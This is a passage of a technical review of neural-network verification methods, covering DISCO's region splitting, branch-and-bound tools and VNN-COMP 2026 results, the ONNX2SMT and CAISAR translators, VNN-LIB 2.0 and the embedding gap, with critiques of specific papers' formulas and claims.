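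Girard-Satabin and colleagues reimplemented the method for their multiplication networks and found that it cut the number of regions by a factor of ten to a hundred in some cases. It also made the networks less accurate, which they consider unsurprising because a network with fewer regions cannot represent behaviour as complicated. Measuring d as straight-line distance gave fewer regions than the two other distances they tried, with about the same accuracy.

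They write that fewer regions led to lower verification times, but of the eight architectures listed both with and without the regularization, DISCO's total time went down with it for two and up for six. It fell from 244 to 16.7 seconds for the seven-input "simple" network and rose from 0.76 to 18.3 seconds for the four-input "big" network. Each row is a separately trained network, chosen for its accuracy, so chance differences between training runs may outweigh the effect of the regularization. Without the regularization, the eight-input "simple" network took 28.8 seconds, far less than the 244 seconds for the seven-input one.

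### Proving only the busiest regions

Regions also differ in how many inputs they contain. Girard-Satabin and colleagues drew 10,000 random inputs for each of several networks, and in some networks very few regions contained almost 70% of the inputs. They suggest that when the full proof would take too much computation, engineers could verify the regions with the most inputs first and accept a partial result.

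This is a weak safety argument. The proof is exact for the regions it covers, but the 70% is a statistical estimate that depends on how the inputs were drawn. Random numbers between 0.5 and 2 are reasonable inputs for a multiplication network, but random pixels are mostly noise, so a camera network would need a sample of real or simulated images. Dangerous inputs, like the white truck against a bright sky, also tend to be rare, so they are likely to fall in the regions left out.

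Partial proofs have a better use, though the paper doesn't propose it. A network computes the state of every neuron whenever it runs, so a car could tell with almost no extra computation whether the current image belongs to a proven region, and fall back on something more cautious if it doesn't. How often it would have to do so is an open question. The paper's other suggestion, using the counts to decide which regions to check first, carries no risk because the remaining regions still get checked.

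### Splitting only when necessary

Earlier methods also followed a network's possible neuron states. DISCO's search closely follows one by Serra, Tjandraatmadja and Ramalingam, who counted regions but did not use them for verification. In 2020, Stanley Bak and colleagues published a verification method that follows neuron states, tracks upper and lower bounds for the variables in each region, and can over-approximate the outputs. Girard-Satabin and colleagues argue that over-approximation makes verification incomplete, whereas DISCO is always complete and needs only one search per network.

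But a tool can over-approximate and remain complete if it splits further whenever the approximation is too coarse. This is the idea of branch and bound, and it usually needs far fewer pieces. In the three-neuron example:

- If y₁ is inactive, then y = y₂ − y₃. Since y₂ is at most 1 and y₃ is never negative, y is at most 1, and there is no need to split further.
- If y₁ is active and y₂ is not, y is at most x₁ + x₂ − 1, which is at most 1.
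- If both are active, y is at most 2x₁ − 1, which is also at most 1.

Three pieces are enough, and the state of y₃ never matters. DISCO splits on y₃ anyway because it finds the regions before checking the property, which allows the regions to be reused.

Some tools cut the input space by halving the range of one input at a time, which is simple and works well for networks with few inputs. *ReCIPH* (2022), which Chihani wrote with Serge Durand, Augustin Lemesle and others, introduced a heuristic for choosing the input to halve. Other tools, including DISCO, split on a neuron's state.

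*Hyperplane Input Space Cuts for Neural Network Verification* (Hjort and Rezine, 2026) combines the two by cutting the input space along a neuron's boundary. Its example is a small network that computes the larger of two inputs, x and y, and has a neuron that switches state where x = y. A single cut along that diagonal separates the neuron's two states, whereas some box will still cross the diagonal however often a tool halves the ranges of x and y.

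On the ACAS Xu networks, their tool needed fewer pieces than ReluVal, an established tool that splits inputs in half, in 93.53% of cases. In one case it needed 64 pieces where ReluVal needed 33,000. But it was faster in only 11.58% of cases, because each cut requires linear programming. DISCO had a similar problem on multiplication, where the search for good pieces took more time than it saved.

The most successful tools make each piece very cheap. α,β-CROWN, which won the annual verification competition VNN-COMP every year from 2021 to 2024 according to *Neural Network Verification with PyRAT* (2024), computes rough linear bounds for many pieces at once on a graphics processor (GPU) and splits those it can't decide. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report that tools of this type did best in both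 2025 and 2026. Girard-Satabin is one of the co-authors. These are some of the 13 tools in the 2026 ranking:

| Place | Tool | Score | How it splits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | α,β-CROWN | 2,344.0 | branch and bound on a GPU, mainly on neuron states |
| 2 | Vibecheck | 2,278.6 | several methods, including branch and bound on a GPU |
| 3 | PyRAT | 1,813.6 | on inputs for small networks, on neurons for larger ReLU networks |
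| 4 | NeuralSAT | 1,725.5 | on neuron states, learning from contradictions as SMT solvers do |
| 11 | nnenum | 489.3 | on neuron states, with several levels of approximation |

PyRAT comes from CEA List and uses the ReCIPH heuristic, so Chihani's institute now relies on branch and bound. nnenum grew out of Bak's path enumeration. Its low ranking is hard to attribute to that method alone, because nnenum ran without a GPU, entered only about half the benchmarks and had 58 answers that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. The scoring deducts 150 points for a wrong answer and awards 10 for a correct one. Bak also created Vibecheck with Doug Wehbe in two months, using the AI coding tool Claude Code.

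α,β-CROWN solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main part of the competition, including many on image classifiers with millions of parameters. That is far beyond anything in the DISCO experiments, but the explosion of cases hasn't gone away. The organisers also describe a test on six image classifiers trained to be easier to verify. With 1,000 seconds for each of 60,000 local-robustness checks, α,β-CROWN ran out of time on 2,994, and on one of the networks it failed to finish one check in seven.

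## From network file to logical formula: ONNX2SMT, ISAIEH and CAISAR

Machine-learning software stores a trained network as a series of operations on large arrays of numbers. An SMT solver needs a logical formula whose variables are single numbers. Girard-Satabin and colleagues wrote a translator, ONNX2SMT, and presented it in the CAMUS paper. It works as follows:

1. It reads the network from an ONNX file. ONNX is a common format started by Facebook and Microsoft, and most machine-learning software can export to it. The file describes the network as a graph whose nodes are operations, such as matrix multiplication, and it also contains the weights.
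2. It converts the graph to an intermediate representation called NIER. This step is needed because ONNX is permissive: PyTorch and TensorFlow, two popular machine-learning libraries, put the same information in different fields.
3. It flattens the arrays, because SMT-LIB, the standard language of SMT solvers, has no type for them. Every pixel, weight and intermediate result becomes a separate variable. The small network for 7 × 7 images has roughly 1,500 weights, so it needs that many variables for the weights alone.
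4. It writes the equations that connect these variables to an SMT-LIB file.
5. A person adds the limits on the inputs and the property to check.

### The printed formula

The CAMUS paper includes extracts from one of these files. With shorter variable names, the main lines are:

```
(declare-fun x8 () Real)
(declare-fun w () Real)
(assert (= w (/ -5585077 33554432)))
...
(assert (or (= x8 0) (= x8 1)))
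(assert (or (= x5 1) (= x6 1) (= x7 1) (= x8 1) ...))
(assert (> y0 y1))
```

SMT-LIB puts each operator before its arguments, so `(> y0 y1)` means y₀ > y₁. The first two lines declare a pixel and a weight. The third gives the weight's exact value (about −0.166) as a fraction, which is possible because computers store such numbers as whole numbers divided by a power of two (here 2²⁵). The last three lines are the handwritten part: every pixel is black (0) or white (1), at least one pixel in the danger zone is white, and output y₀ is greater than output y₁.

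Another printed line looks wrong. It should calculate a neuron's weighted sum, w₈x₈ + w₇x₇ + …, but its brackets give

x₈ × (w₈ + x₇ × (w₇ + x₆ × (…))).

If x₈ is black, this whole expression is zero whatever the other pixels are. A program would produce this if it moved the operators to the front without giving multiplication precedence over addition. The 2019 and 2020 versions of the paper both print the line this way. The mistake may affect only the printed extract, but if it was also in the files the solvers received, the UNSAT results of the obstacle experiment apply to a different function from the trained network.

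### One inequality, two meanings

The solver searches for an image that satisfies all the lines at once. UNSAT means that no image with an obstacle in the danger zone gives y₀ > y₁. Whether this is the desired result depends on what y₀ and y₁ stand for.

In the 2019 preprint, Girard-Satabin and colleagues label the inequality as the negation of the property, so y₀ > y₁ means that the network has missed an obstacle, and UNSAT proves that it never does. In the 2020 version, the comment above the same inequality describes the property itself, that the score for "obstacle" is always higher than the score for "no obstacle". If so, then y₀ > y₁ means a correct detection, and UNSAT would prove that the network never makes one.

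The 2019 label is almost certainly right, since the 2020 caption also gives the solver's goal as finding a counterexample. But neither version identifies the outputs, and the text describes a network with only one output node. Girard's 2018 slide had a similar problem. Even on the favourable reading, there is a small gap because the opposite of "y₁ is higher than y₀" is y₀ ≥ y₁, so the formula doesn't rule out ties.

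### ISAIEH

The thesis prototype, ISAIEH (Inter Standard Artificial Intelligence Encoding Hub), also reads ONNX files and writes SMT-LIB. Girard-Satabin and colleagues describe three more functions in the DISCO paper. ISAIEH can write linear-programming problems, fulfilling a plan in the CAMUS paper to support more kinds of solver. It performs symbolic propagation, expressing each neuron's value as a formula in the network's inputs. It also uses these formulas to find the boundaries of the linear regions and list the regions for DISCO.

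In 2021 the public repository contained only the SMT implementation. The full DISCO code was still under review for an open-source release.

### CAISAR

By 2022, researchers had produced more than 20 tools for verifying machine learning in under five years, with different input formats and strengths. *CAISAR* (Girard-Satabin, Alberti and colleagues, 2022) presented a platform that gives users a single way to work with many of them. Chihani and his four co-authors were all from CEA List. CAISAR builds on Why3, an established platform for verifying ordinary programs, and users write specifications in Why3's language, WhyML.

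A user writes the property and names the files that contain the network and any data. CAISAR loads the files, replaces statements about whole vectors with statements about their elements, and translates the result for the chosen tool. If the tool searches for counterexamples, CAISAR negates the property automatically, so the user no longer has to do this by hand, which caused the confusion in the CAMUS formula.

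The 2025 version translates specifications for nine tools. Three are general SMT solvers (CVC5, Z3 and Alt-Ergo). The others are α,β-CROWN, PyRAT, Marabou, nnenum, SAVer and AIMOS, although AIMOS only runs tests and doesn't prove anything. SAVer is for support vector machines, an older kind of classifier that CAISAR can also convert into its network representation. On ten robustness problems, Alberti and colleagues found that PyRAT, working through CAISAR, gave the same answers as SAVer but took 350 to 550 times as long, about 20 seconds instead of 0.05. However, SAVer can only check robustness.

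CAISAR builds on the thesis's translation work but uses neither of its two main ideas. Alberti and colleagues cite the CAMUS paper once, as the earlier work behind their translation into SMT-LIB. Their intermediate representation, NIR, has almost the same name as NIER and does the same job. They don't use simulators to write specifications, and they don't cite DISCO, which the 2022 paper mentions only as one of several splitting methods that CAISAR could add later.

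### The limits of VNN-LIB

Specialised tools read the ONNX file directly, so they don't need the whole network as a formula. They read the property from a second file, written in VNN-LIB, a standard language based on a small part of SMT-LIB. The annual verification competition uses these two formats.

Alberti and colleagues argue that VNN-LIB was designed for local robustness and has helped to keep research focused on it. In its original version, a property could put bounds on the inputs and outputs of one network and compare the outputs with each other. It could not require two networks to give similar answers, or describe what happens when one network's output is another's input. The files are also long. In an example from Cordeiro and colleagues, the robustness of a digit classifier around one image takes one line of mathematics but a couple of thousand lines of VNN-LIB. Users also had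 to negate their properties by hand.

The other reason Alberti and colleagues give for the focus on robustness is the lack of specifications, the problem CAMUS was supposed to solve for images. Five years later, two of CAMUS's inventors describe the problem again, but they ask for more expressive specification languages and don't offer CAMUS as a solution. A more expressive language makes a property easier to write once somebody knows what it is, but it doesn't provide the definition of a pedestrian that such a property would need.

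CAISAR gets around VNN-LIB's limits by moving part of the property into the network. Suppose a user wants to prove that

nn₂(nn₁(x₁), x₁ + e) + nn₁(x₀) > 0

for all x₀, x₁ and e within certain bounds. This uses two networks, feeds one into the other and does some arithmetic on an input. CAISAR builds a third network, nn₃, that performs the entire calculation on the left, and writes it as a new ONNX file. What remains is nn₃(x₀, x₁, e) > 0, which has one network and a simple condition on its output, so existing tools can read it without modification.

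Version 2.0 added this feature in June 2024, according to the release notes in OCaml's *package caisar* (2024). Four months earlier, *Compiling High-Level Neural Network Specifications into VNN-LIB Queries* (2024) had criticised CAISAR and similar languages for letting a specification use only one network, and only once.

Version 2.0 of the VNN-LIB standard now also allows several networks and conditions on hidden layers. Daggitt (2025) announced it in *Release of Version 2.0 of VNN-LIB standard* in December 2025, a month after Alberti and colleagues presented their paper. Roy, Antony and colleagues (2026), in *VNN-LIB 2.0*, set out its formal basis and object to merging networks. If a property uses the same network twice, a merged file prevents the solver from reusing results about one copy for the other. The merged file also differs from the one that runs in the finished product. This is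 a fair criticism of CAISAR's method, but users can't do without merging until verification tools support the new version.

### The embedding gap

Even a correctly written property may differ from the one a tool checks. Networks usually work on numbers that the surrounding program has rescaled, so a rule written in feet and seconds has to be converted before a tool can check it. Researchers call this difference between the user's terms and the network's terms the "embedding gap".

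One ACAS Xu rule requires the score for "clear of conflict" to be at most 1,500 when the intruder is far away and slow. This score is the network's raw output multiplied by about 373.95, plus 7.52, so tools normally check that the raw output is at most 3.99. Someone has to calculate this limit and the matching limits for the five inputs. If they make a mistake, the tool may return a valid proof of the wrong rule.

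In CAISAR, the user can include the rescaling formulas in the specification and state the rule in its original units. CAISAR then builds the rescaling into the network file. Alberti and colleagues tested this on ten ACAS Xu properties:

| Tool | Properties decided with rescaled numbers | Properties decided with original units |
|---|---|---|
| nnenum | 10 | 7 (3 crashes) |
| PyRAT | 6 | 2 (8 timeouts) |

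Marabou couldn't read the modified networks because it lacks one of the operations CAISAR adds. Its Python version could read them, but reported counterexamples to four properties that nnenum proved from the same specifications. For one of these properties, it reported a counterexample even with the rescaled numbers, where the ordinary version of Marabou had found a proof. Running several tools on one specification is a good way to catch such errors. But the slowdown is discouraging, since these networks have only five inputs and the added operations are simple arithmetic.

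Cordeiro and colleagues, including Girard-Satabin, wrote in January 2025 that only one language, Vehicle, tried to close the embedding gap. Vehicle can also pass a proved property of a network to Agda, a program for checking mathematical proofs, for use in a proof about a larger system. CAISAR supports more verification tools than Vehicle. Its release notes show that it already had the ACAS Xu rescaling example in June 2024, so the 2025 comparison probably understated what CAISAR could do.

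### A simulator as the first of two networks

Cordeiro and colleagues define an embedding as a function that turns things people understand into the vectors a network receives. By this definition, a CAMUS simulator is an embedding, because it turns a scene description into pixels. None of these papers makes this connection. CAISAR's method for joining networks suggests how to write the CAMUS property when the simulator is itself a network.

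One of the examples in the 2025 paper passes a slightly altered input through a first network, gives the result to a second, and requires the second to choose the correct class. CAISAR writes the application of a network to a vector as @@, so the two steps are:

out₁ = nn₁ @@ x, then out₂ = nn₂ @@ out₁.

Let nn₁ be an image generator g and nn₂ a perception network p. The input is a scene s, out₁ is the image, and out₂ is p's estimate of the scene. The relaxed CAMUS property then requires each element of out₂ to be within ε of the matching element of s. CAISAR could merge g, p and the subtraction into one network whose only inputs are the scene parameters. The merging would not be new, since Sydney Katz and colleagues had already joined a generator to an aircraft controller in 2021. But CAISAR would let engineers state the requirement in terms of scenes and have software build the merged network.

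VNN-LIB 2.0 should make even the merging unnecessary, because its grammar lets a user declare both networks and require each input of p to equal the corresponding output of g. This is also an inference, since Roy and colleagues don't discuss simulators.

Alberti and colleagues gave three tools an hour each to prove the property in their example. nnenum and PyRAT ran out of time, and the Python version of Marabou failed to prove the property, probably because it found a counterexample. Because it gave false counterexamples on ACAS Xu, this result needs checking. Every tool timed out on a second example, which was to check whether two networks with five inputs always give outputs within 0.125 of each other.
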